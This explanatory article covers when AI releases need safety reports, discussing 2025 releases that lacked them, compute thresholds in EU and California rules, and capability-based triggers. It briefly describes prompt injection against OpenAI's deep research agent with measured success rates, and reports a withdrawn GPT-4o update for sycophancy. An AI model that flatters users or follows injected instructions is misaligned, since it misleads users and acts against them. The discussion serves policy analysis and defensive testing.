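# Criteria for deciding which AI model releases need safety documentation

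## Safety documents and the releases of 2025 that lacked them

Many times a year, AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI release new models, smaller or faster variants, and updates to existing models. Some releases come with a safety report, a public document on the model's evaluations, risks and safeguards. OpenAI calls this a system card, Google calls it a model card, and the term in California law is transparency report. Other releases come with little more than a blog post. There is no agreed rule for which releases need a safety report, and in 2025 developers released several prominent models without one or published it weeks later. Proposals range from requiring a report with every release to basing the requirement on how much computation was used to train the model.

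### What a safety report contains, and who reads it

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is a full example of a safety document. Deep research is an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own. It searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. The card first explains how OpenAI trained the model and then covers each risk, usually describing the danger and the countermeasure and giving a measurement. One risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI staged such attacks on the version it launched and on one without the new safeguards. An attack through images, meant to plant a random location in the answer, succeeded in 18.5% of 27 attempts without the safeguards and 2.6% of 38 attempts with them, though these samples are small. The card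 also covers forbidden content, privacy, running code, bias and false statements.

In the last part of the card, OpenAI grades the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Deep research received a Medium rating in all four categories used at the time: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Under the rules then in force, a High rating after safeguards would have barred the launch.

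Safety reports disclose developers' judgments as well as measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards for that rating, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Lawmakers, journalists, researchers and software developers all read these documents. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians complained that one Google model card was late and lacked detail on outside testing. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, on the same card. It lacked results from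 red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. Bankston took this as a sign that Google had not finished its safety testing before release. He allowed that Google might instead have a new policy of holding results back until all users had the model, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

### Why a developer might not write one each time

The most obvious reason some releases lack safety documents is that companies release so many models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has 23 entries dated between January and September 2026, or about one every twelve days: thirteen for Gemini models, four for music and video generators, three for robotics and three for Gemma, Google's family of open models. One of those entries covers four audio products. A card on the scale of OpenAI's for deep research requires outside testers, new test sets and internal review.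 To handle the load, Google splits its documentation into short model cards and a detailed technical report for each model family.

A new report may also add little. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for a version of GPT-5's reasoning model that spends more computation on each answer, because it regarded the existing results as "strong proxies". Developers also put more effort into evaluating more novel releases. In its *Gemini 2.5* announcement of May 2025, Google said it was taking extra time over safety evaluations of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode, because the mode was "defining the frontier".

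Critics suspect that companies also skip reports because of competition. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that the pressure on these companies to be first and fastest had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can have a sound reason for skipping some reports and a commercial interest in stretching that reason to cover others. It therefore matters who writes the rule on which releases need reports, and how precisely they write it.

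### Terms for comparing one release with another

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is a training run on a huge body of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Post-training follows the first large run and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI produced deep research by using reinforcement learning to train an early version of its o3 reasoning model on browsing tasks. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, at much lower cost.

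A model can also gain abilities without further training. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts but does not change its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). For one widely used coding test, Google's scaffold draws several attempts from the model and then ranks them using the model's own judgment. Scaffolds make launch-day scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the new agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions, while the best of OpenAI's earlier models scored 13.0%. But deep research had a browser and a programming tool during the exam, and the table does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the training.

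A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a new or updated safety report. Many proposed triggers depend on how much a model has changed from a baseline model, the earlier model it is compared with. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI chose its baselines by role, comparing the reasoning version with o3 and the fast version with GPT-4o. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro on everyday content safety, although a 2.0 generation had come in between. The choice of baseline can determine whether a release meets the trigger. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was an advance on GPT-4o but far behind o3.

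Any trigger will sometimes miss a significant release, leaving it undocumented, or raise a false alarm over a trivial one. Loosening a trigger to reduce false alarms usually causes more misses. How to weigh one against the other depends on how burdensome a report is to produce and how much harm an undocumented change could do.

### Covered by the rules, or obliged to report again

Much of the argument over missing reports confuses coverage with triggering. Coverage is whether a set of rules applies to a model or its developer at all. Triggering is whether a particular release or change by a covered developer requires a new document. For example, a company can fully accept that its flagship model needs a safety report and still deny that a later update to the model needs another.

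The voluntary pledges that governed most of the field in 2025 were fairly clear about which models they covered but vague about when a release required a report. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that description. The reports were to include the safety evaluations the companies had run, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. A report was due for each "new significant" public release, but each company could decide for itself which of its releases were significant.

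At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risk assessments. The commitments set no deadline for this reporting, so when the British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its promise and Google maintained that it was keeping it, the text allowed both readings. The parliamentarians then asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, in effect a trigger for documentation, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every future release.

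### Five disputed releases

OpenAI launched Deep research, its research agent, on February 2, 2025, without a system card. Only subscribers to its Pro plan had access, with up to 100 queries a month. The next day OpenAI added a note to the announcement saying that it had tested the early version of o3 inside the product, rated it Medium risk, and tested further for the dangers of web browsing. It said it would publish a system card when it widened access to the cheaper Plus plan. On February 5 it extended access to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, still without a card. The card appeared on February 25, which by OpenAI's own dates was 23 days after the launch. Willison (2025), an independent software developer who writes about AI tools, noted that day that Plus subscribers were getting access.

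OpenAI therefore did what it had said it would do, but critics objected that it launched the product before publishing the card. In *We're in Deep Research*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the launch strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul pledges. He quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who regretted that OpenAI had offered neither a card nor even a brief account of its red-teaming. OpenAI's defence, judging by the card, is that it used the limited release for further human and automated testing before the wider launch.

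Google released **Gemini 2.5 Pro** on March 25, 2025, under the label "Experimental", but it was a major upgrade. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) credited the gains to a significantly better base model and improved post-training, and claimed that the model ranked first by a significant margin on LMArena, a leaderboard of human preferences. At first, the model was available through Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, and the paid tier of the Gemini app. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had opened it within days to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

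Google justified the missing model card by calling the release experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, said on April 3 that an experimental release was limited and meant to gather feedback before the production launch, and that Google would publish a model card on the completed safety tests with that launch. The parliamentarians replied that calling a public model experimental did not free Google from its obligations. A model that stays experimental may also never get a model card. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote records that this model only ever had an experimental release.

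Google dated the first version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card April 16, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated May 9, reports that the March model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which the company considers a model a significant risk of severe harm without added protection. But the model had crossed an internal alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks, and Google was responding with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for more than a month before such details appeared. A longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to Nolan. Google called any suggestion that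 it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, but only after the March release.

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models on April 14, 2025, and advertised better performance than some of its existing models, especially in programming. It published no system card and didn't plan to. A spokesperson told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days later with a safety report, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

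Published scores support that comparison. In the table in Google's May card, GPT-4.1 scores 66.3% to o3's 83.3% on a test of graduate-level science, and 54.6% to 69.1% on a test of repairing real software. The comparison doesn't establish the model's absolute risk. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had itself presented GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's reason, that only models at the frontier need reports, would apply however many people used the model, unlike the "experimental" label. OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its consumer product, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*.

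**The April update to GPT-4o.** In April 2025 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT and soon withdrew it for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say. The update changed a widely used product without changing its name, and OpenAI issued no new safety report with it. OpenAI explained its response in May. According to its later summary in the GPT-5 card, it rolled back the new version and edited the remaining version's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

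The GPT-5 card, published on August 7, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, on a test where lower is better. The GPT-4o score is for the version current that summer, not the one OpenAI withdrew. GPT-4o is the only one of the five cases in which the developer withdrew the release. The dispute is only about whether that release required new safety documentation, since OpenAI had published a safety evaluation of GPT-4o long before.

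**Grok 4.** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. At the end of August, TIME reported that the company had yet to publish a safety report for it, and the article gave no explanation from xAI. The case drew less organised protest than Gemini did. The British letter came from the campaign group PauseAI. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, said the group was also worried about other apparent violations but had picked Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

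| Release | Date (2025) | What was new | Safety report | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2, Pro users | Web-browsing agent built on an early o3 | February 25, with access for Plus users | Card to accompany wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (Google) | March 25 | New base model and improved post-training | Short card April 16; detailed evaluations April 28 | "Experimental" release; card to come with production launch |
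| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | Model family with stronger programming | None at launch, none planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | April, then withdrawn | New version of a model already in ChatGPT | None with the update; explanation in May | None reported |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | New model in the Grok series | None by late August, according to TIME | None reported |

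## Training compute as the test

In 2025, Google and OpenAI relied on the labels "experimental" and "not a frontier model", which have no agreed definition. Training compute is a numerical alternative. The EU and California already use it to decide which models their rules on advanced AI cover, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used it in their first safety frameworks to decide when to test a model again.

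### The case for counting operations

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it, so regulators can apply a compute threshold earlier than any test of the finished model. Companies reserve chips and money for a large training run well in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's higher compute threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate compute before the main training run starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judge that developers are typically certain enough of their estimate one to three weeks before that run. Regulators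 can use the warning to prepare, although they don't yet have a model to examine.

More compute has also generally produced more capable models. As developers increase a model's size and the amount of training data, its error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower error. The compute used to train leading models grew by about eight orders of magnitude in a decade, and language models improved greatly over the same period. When developers found more efficient methods, they tended to use the savings to train larger models.

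Compute is also a practical test because it is a single figure that combines the size of a model with the size of its training data. It tracks cost, and Erben and colleagues put 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million, so a threshold at that level exempts most small firms and university groups. A cloud provider can also estimate a customer's total from the chips rented, without seeing the model's design.

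Supporters of compute thresholds acknowledge that compute tracks capability only roughly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The Commission describes compute as an imperfect proxy for capability but uses it as the most suitable measure for now.

### How developers count FLOP

A developer can count operations from its hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that peak the chips achieved (U):

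C = N × L × H × U

The Commission gives the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds. Using chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 50% utilisation, the training takes about 10²³ FLOP.

The architecture method needs no record of the chips. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (parameters are, in essence, the model's weights). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of training tokens (D):

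C ≈ 6 × P × D

By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the developer counts only the active parameters.

The short formula is a good approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, Erben and colleagues obtain 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with it and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a fuller calculation that accounts for long training texts. Hardware and architecture estimates agree less closely, differing by a factor of 1.4 on average in a comparison of 23 models.

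The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. Errors of this size matter a good deal when a rule depends on whether an update added a fifth or a third to an earlier total, though they hardly matter when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

Deciding which operations to include is harder than the arithmetic. For its lower threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the higher one, it counts nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including post-training and the production of private synthetic data (training material generated by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does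 not have to count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, or training auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues would leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models, although the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They would also not require developers to track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks.

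### Fixed thresholds

The EU has two fixed thresholds. Above the first, 10²³ FLOP, the Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The developer must then keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of models with about one billion parameters. The eight examples it gives range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A system that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow job.

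The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Most of this documentation goes to regulators and business customers, so meeting the EU thresholds does not by itself result in a public safety report.

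California's threshold leads to a public document. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No known model had passed that figure when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in February 2025.

Setting a compute threshold is partly a decision about how many models a regulator can handle. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the European Commission's guidelines kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

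A compute threshold meant to catch a given level of danger would have to fall over time, because as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Regulators who want to cover only the leading models would instead have to raise the threshold, since the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and suggest that regulators review the threshold twice a year.

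A fixed compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, but it is a poor way to decide which updates to those models need safety documentation. Once a model has crossed the threshold, every later version has too, whether the developer corrected a formatting habit or made the model far better at finding security flaws. To distinguish between those updates, a rule has to require a comparison of the new version with a baseline model.

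### Multiples of an earlier model

The simplest such comparison uses a multiple of the baseline compute. For example, the developer might test again once compute has doubled. Scaling laws support this choice because they predict that each doubling will cut a model's prediction error by about the same proportion, whether the doubling starts from 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three companies had published detailed safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Each framework set the interval between tests as a multiple of effective compute. OpenAI introduced its framework in December 2023 and promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" in a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling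 Policy of September 2023 set the interval at four times. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a target of six times, plus a further round of tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These intervals applied to internal tests for dangerous capabilities and did not set deadlines for public safety reports.

All three companies specified effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models with equal values should be equally capable. Google DeepMind defined it as a performance measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

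When evaluations are further apart, they must give earlier warning. Google DeepMind planned to design its tests to trigger while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical capability level. At the 2018 to 2024 growth rate, the raw training compute of leading models would double in five to six months and grow sixfold in 13 to 16 months. Effective compute would take less time because it also includes algorithmic progress.

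Later versions of these frameworks rely more on measured capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to models flagged by an "alert threshold" in the company's tests. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic kept its factor of four when it revised its policy in October 2024, but only as one of two signs that a model had become "notably more capable". The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

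### The one-third rule

While developers were moving away from multiples, the European Commission adopted one for downstream modifiers, the people or companies that modify another company's model. A modifier takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later versions the Commission treats as the same model.

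The Commission made the rule relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, people who modify large models would face obligations for changes that others could make to small models without any. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model significantly, but it gives no measurements to support choosing a third rather than, say, a tenth. It also concedes that few modifications may currently reach that threshold.

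Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so a modifier often cannot know the original figure. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission sets the limit at a third of a fixed threshold. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

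A modifier who crosses the limit has less to document than the developer of a new model. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the modifier documents only the changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for modifications. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For a model just above the bill's general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that was about 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one-third. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would have been only 3%, so the bill would have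 covered proportionally smaller modifications as models grew.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which raises training compute by 20% to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that the model failed most tasks on a test of cyberattack skills before the reinforcement learning and completes most of them afterward. The table shows how much further training would trigger each rule. It treats the companies' multiples as if they referred to raw compute, and the two EU rows apply only if an outside company makes the change.

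| Rule | Further training needed (FLOP) | Is 6 × 10²⁴ enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule, original compute known | More than 10²⁵ | No |
| EU one-third rule, original compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Twofold increase (OpenAI, 2023) | 3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023) | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No |
| California's 10²⁶ threshold | More than 7 × 10²⁵ | No |

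The single "yes" arises because an outside company does not know the original compute, not because of the jump in capability. A company that knew the figure would not have to document the same change. The gap between the limits for informed and uninformed modifiers widens for smaller models. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP for a modifier who knows this and about a thirtieth of that for one who does not.

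Measuring effective compute might have caught the example, because getting the same improvement from extra pre-training could easily have taken more than double the compute. But the company would have to test the new model to find that out. It would then be applying a capability test expressed in units of compute, without the advantage of knowing the number in advance.

The accounting rules could also hide the update. The reinforcement learning makes up 17% of the model's total compute, below the 20% that Erben and colleagues would exempt from detailed tracking. If a rule compares each version only with the previous one, a developer could also split a large update into several small ones.

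### Where compute and capability come apart

The example resembles what developers now do. Until recently, post-training took a small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B on example answers used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, the first large run. For R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, they cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the total. That equals about 25% of the pre-training compute, so even this unusually large share would fall short of the EU's one-third threshold. Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier.

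Post-training improved R1's reasoning disproportionately, though Erben and colleagues caution that one model may not be representative. They also describe an older experiment in which fine-tuning a small model of 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data raised its score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. The gain was on one kind of problem, and small models still seem less flexible than large ones across subjects.

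Training compute helps predict a model's average performance across many tasks, but Erben and colleagues say it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. The most serious parts of a safety report concern particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. One of those abilities could reach a dangerous level while the model's overall scores barely changed.

Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and capability. A student model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the short formula, whether its teacher took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. The Commission tells developers to exclude the teacher's own training compute. When they check a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, they must count the compute the teacher used to generate any private data, but this can be a small fraction of the compute used to train the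 teacher. The student may therefore fall well under the threshold while inheriting much of the teacher's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation as one of four main loopholes, along with fine-tuning, the expansion of an existing model, and inference.

Inference is the computation a model performs when it answers a question. A developer can increase it without changing training compute, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues place these techniques outside the scope of thresholds for developers because they expect downstream companies to apply them. That reasoning doesn't fit Google's Deep Think or the extended reasoning version of GPT-5, which came from the developers themselves.

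The study does count such computation when it happens during training. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Leaving out the search would have missed more than 99% of the training computation.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was too unpredictable to base regulation on. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, builds on her work and adds that risk also depends on factors other than capability. Many defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and a less direct one than capability. The paper still favours using compute thresholds as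 an easy way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then using capability tests and risk estimates to decide what happens next.

This reply works well for deciding coverage. A false alarm matters little if the developer can show that its large model is harmless, which the AI Act allows. For models that the threshold misses, Erben and colleagues point to the Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Designation is a weaker safeguard than the threshold because officials or the Commission's scientific panel must first notice that the model is dangerous, quite possibly without a safety report to alert them.

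The reply works less well for updates. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds would fail if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, and cited the continued growth in training compute. But that growth shows only that developers were still building larger models. They could also have been making large improvements to their existing models, and for those updates a developer can most plausibly claim that the earlier safety report is enough.

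Lowering the threshold would not solve this. When the Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on Meta's model, one stage of post-training taught the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. It raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2, and they warn that such techniques can strengthen specific abilities much more than the average. To catch that stage, the threshold would have to be about a thousandth of one percent of the original training compute, which almost any fine-tuning would reach.

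## Capability and behaviour change as the test

Compute rules work badly for updates because a small amount of post-training can change a model a great deal. The alternative is to measure the model itself. A safety report describes what a model can do and what it tends to do, so it goes out of date when either one changes. A rule could require a new report whenever that happens.

Such a trigger does not depend on how the developer produced the change. A small round of reinforcement learning would count as much as a huge training run if both led to the same gain. Changes that don't affect behaviour would not count, so a developer that moves a model to different chips, or stores its weights in another file format, has nothing new to report as long as the outputs stay the same. In the worked example above, a test of cyberattack skills before and after the reinforcement learning would have immediately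 shown the jump that most of the compute rules missed.

The most detailed plan for measuring such changes is in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study that Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They ask when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model under the AI Act and so carry the documentation duties of one. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, but they think a regulator can measure how far its behaviour has changed. The Commission's own guidelines use the one-third compute rule instead.

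### Capability profiles

Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. A capability profile is a set of scores that state how difficult a task a model can manage in each of several domains. The domains come from a companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, which drew up a list of 14 cognitive abilities from research on human and artificial intelligence. To spare developers work, it cut the list to four domains:

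- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The scoring method, called Annotated Demand Levels, labels test questions by how much they demand of each ability. A model's score in a domain depends on how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. Two models can fail on different questions and still have the same profile if their success rates match at every level.

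To compare two profiles, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two distances. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences across the domains. The L-infinity distance takes only the largest difference. For an original profile Cₒ and an altered profile Cₐ with n domains:

L1 = |Cₒ,₁ − Cₐ,₁| + … + |Cₒ,ₙ − Cₐ,ₙ|

L-infinity = the largest of |Cₒ,₁ − Cₐ,₁|, …, |Cₒ,ₙ − Cₐ,ₙ|

Suppose a developer updates a model twice, with these invented scores:

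| Version | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Quantitative and logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| First update | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Second update | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The first update changes the scores by 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, an L1 distance of 0.6. The second changes them by 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, an L1 distance of 0.8. The L1 distance from the original to the final version is 1.4, the sum of the distances for the two updates. The L-infinity distances for the two updates are 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5, but the L-infinity distance from the original to the final version is 0.4.

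Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts changes in every domain and is additive, which suits a model that changes incrementally. With a threshold of 1.0, neither update would trigger a report alone but the two together would, provided the developer measures from the original version. L1 distances add up this way only while each score keeps moving in the same direction. If one update raised the reasoning score by 0.5 and the next lowered it by 0.5, the steps would total 1.0 but the distance from the original would be zero. Additivity is also less useful to a developer that has kept the original profile and can calculate either distance from it directly.

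For safety, the more important difference is how each distance treats a change concentrated in one capability. If an update raises only the reasoning score, from 3.2 to 3.8, its L1 distance is 0.6, the same as for the small, even gains of the first update above. Its L-infinity distance is also 0.6, which is three times that of the first update. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that L-infinity is useful for checking that no single capability has moved too far.

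### Comparing models answer by answer

The study's other measure compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It uses Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure introduced by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Simply counting matching answers would make accurate models look alike, because they often agree just by being right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions, whereas two with 50% accuracy would both be right on only 25%. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

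CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative score means they agree less often than expected by chance.

An original model and a modified version might each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 75% of them. If their answers were independent, the chance that both are right would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both pick the same one of the three wrong options would be 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.013. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.653, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Comparing accuracy would show no change, although the models disagree on a quarter of the questions.

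The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, instead of only its final choice. To get the observed agreement on a question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the results. This captures changes in confidence, but a model can score low even against an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 80% on every question and splits the rest equally among the other three. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.653, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA is 0. A regulator using the full version as a trigger would need to score the original model against itself before treating a low score as evidence of a new model.

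Goel and colleagues developed CAPA, a measure of similarity between AI models, to study models that grade other models' answers. Across nine of these judges, they found that a judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The average correlation was 0.84, and the link persisted after they controlled for accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite these results as evidence that CAPA reflects overall behaviour. But a link between similarity and grading does not establish that a low CAPA score signals a change in safety.

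The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. An update might change many individual answers but leave the profile intact. Another might preserve every answer up to some level of difficulty and greatly improve the model on the next level, which would change the profile a lot but CAPA only a little. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the choice as a value judgment about which changes matter. They favour profiles because a general-purpose model is defined by its range, and comparing individual answers would require either a narrow set of questions or an impractically large one.

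They decline to set a threshold for either measure. They regard this as a policy choice, which officials should make using data on how many modified models would exceed each possible threshold. The threshold has to be above zero because a model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next.

### Gains in a single dangerous domain

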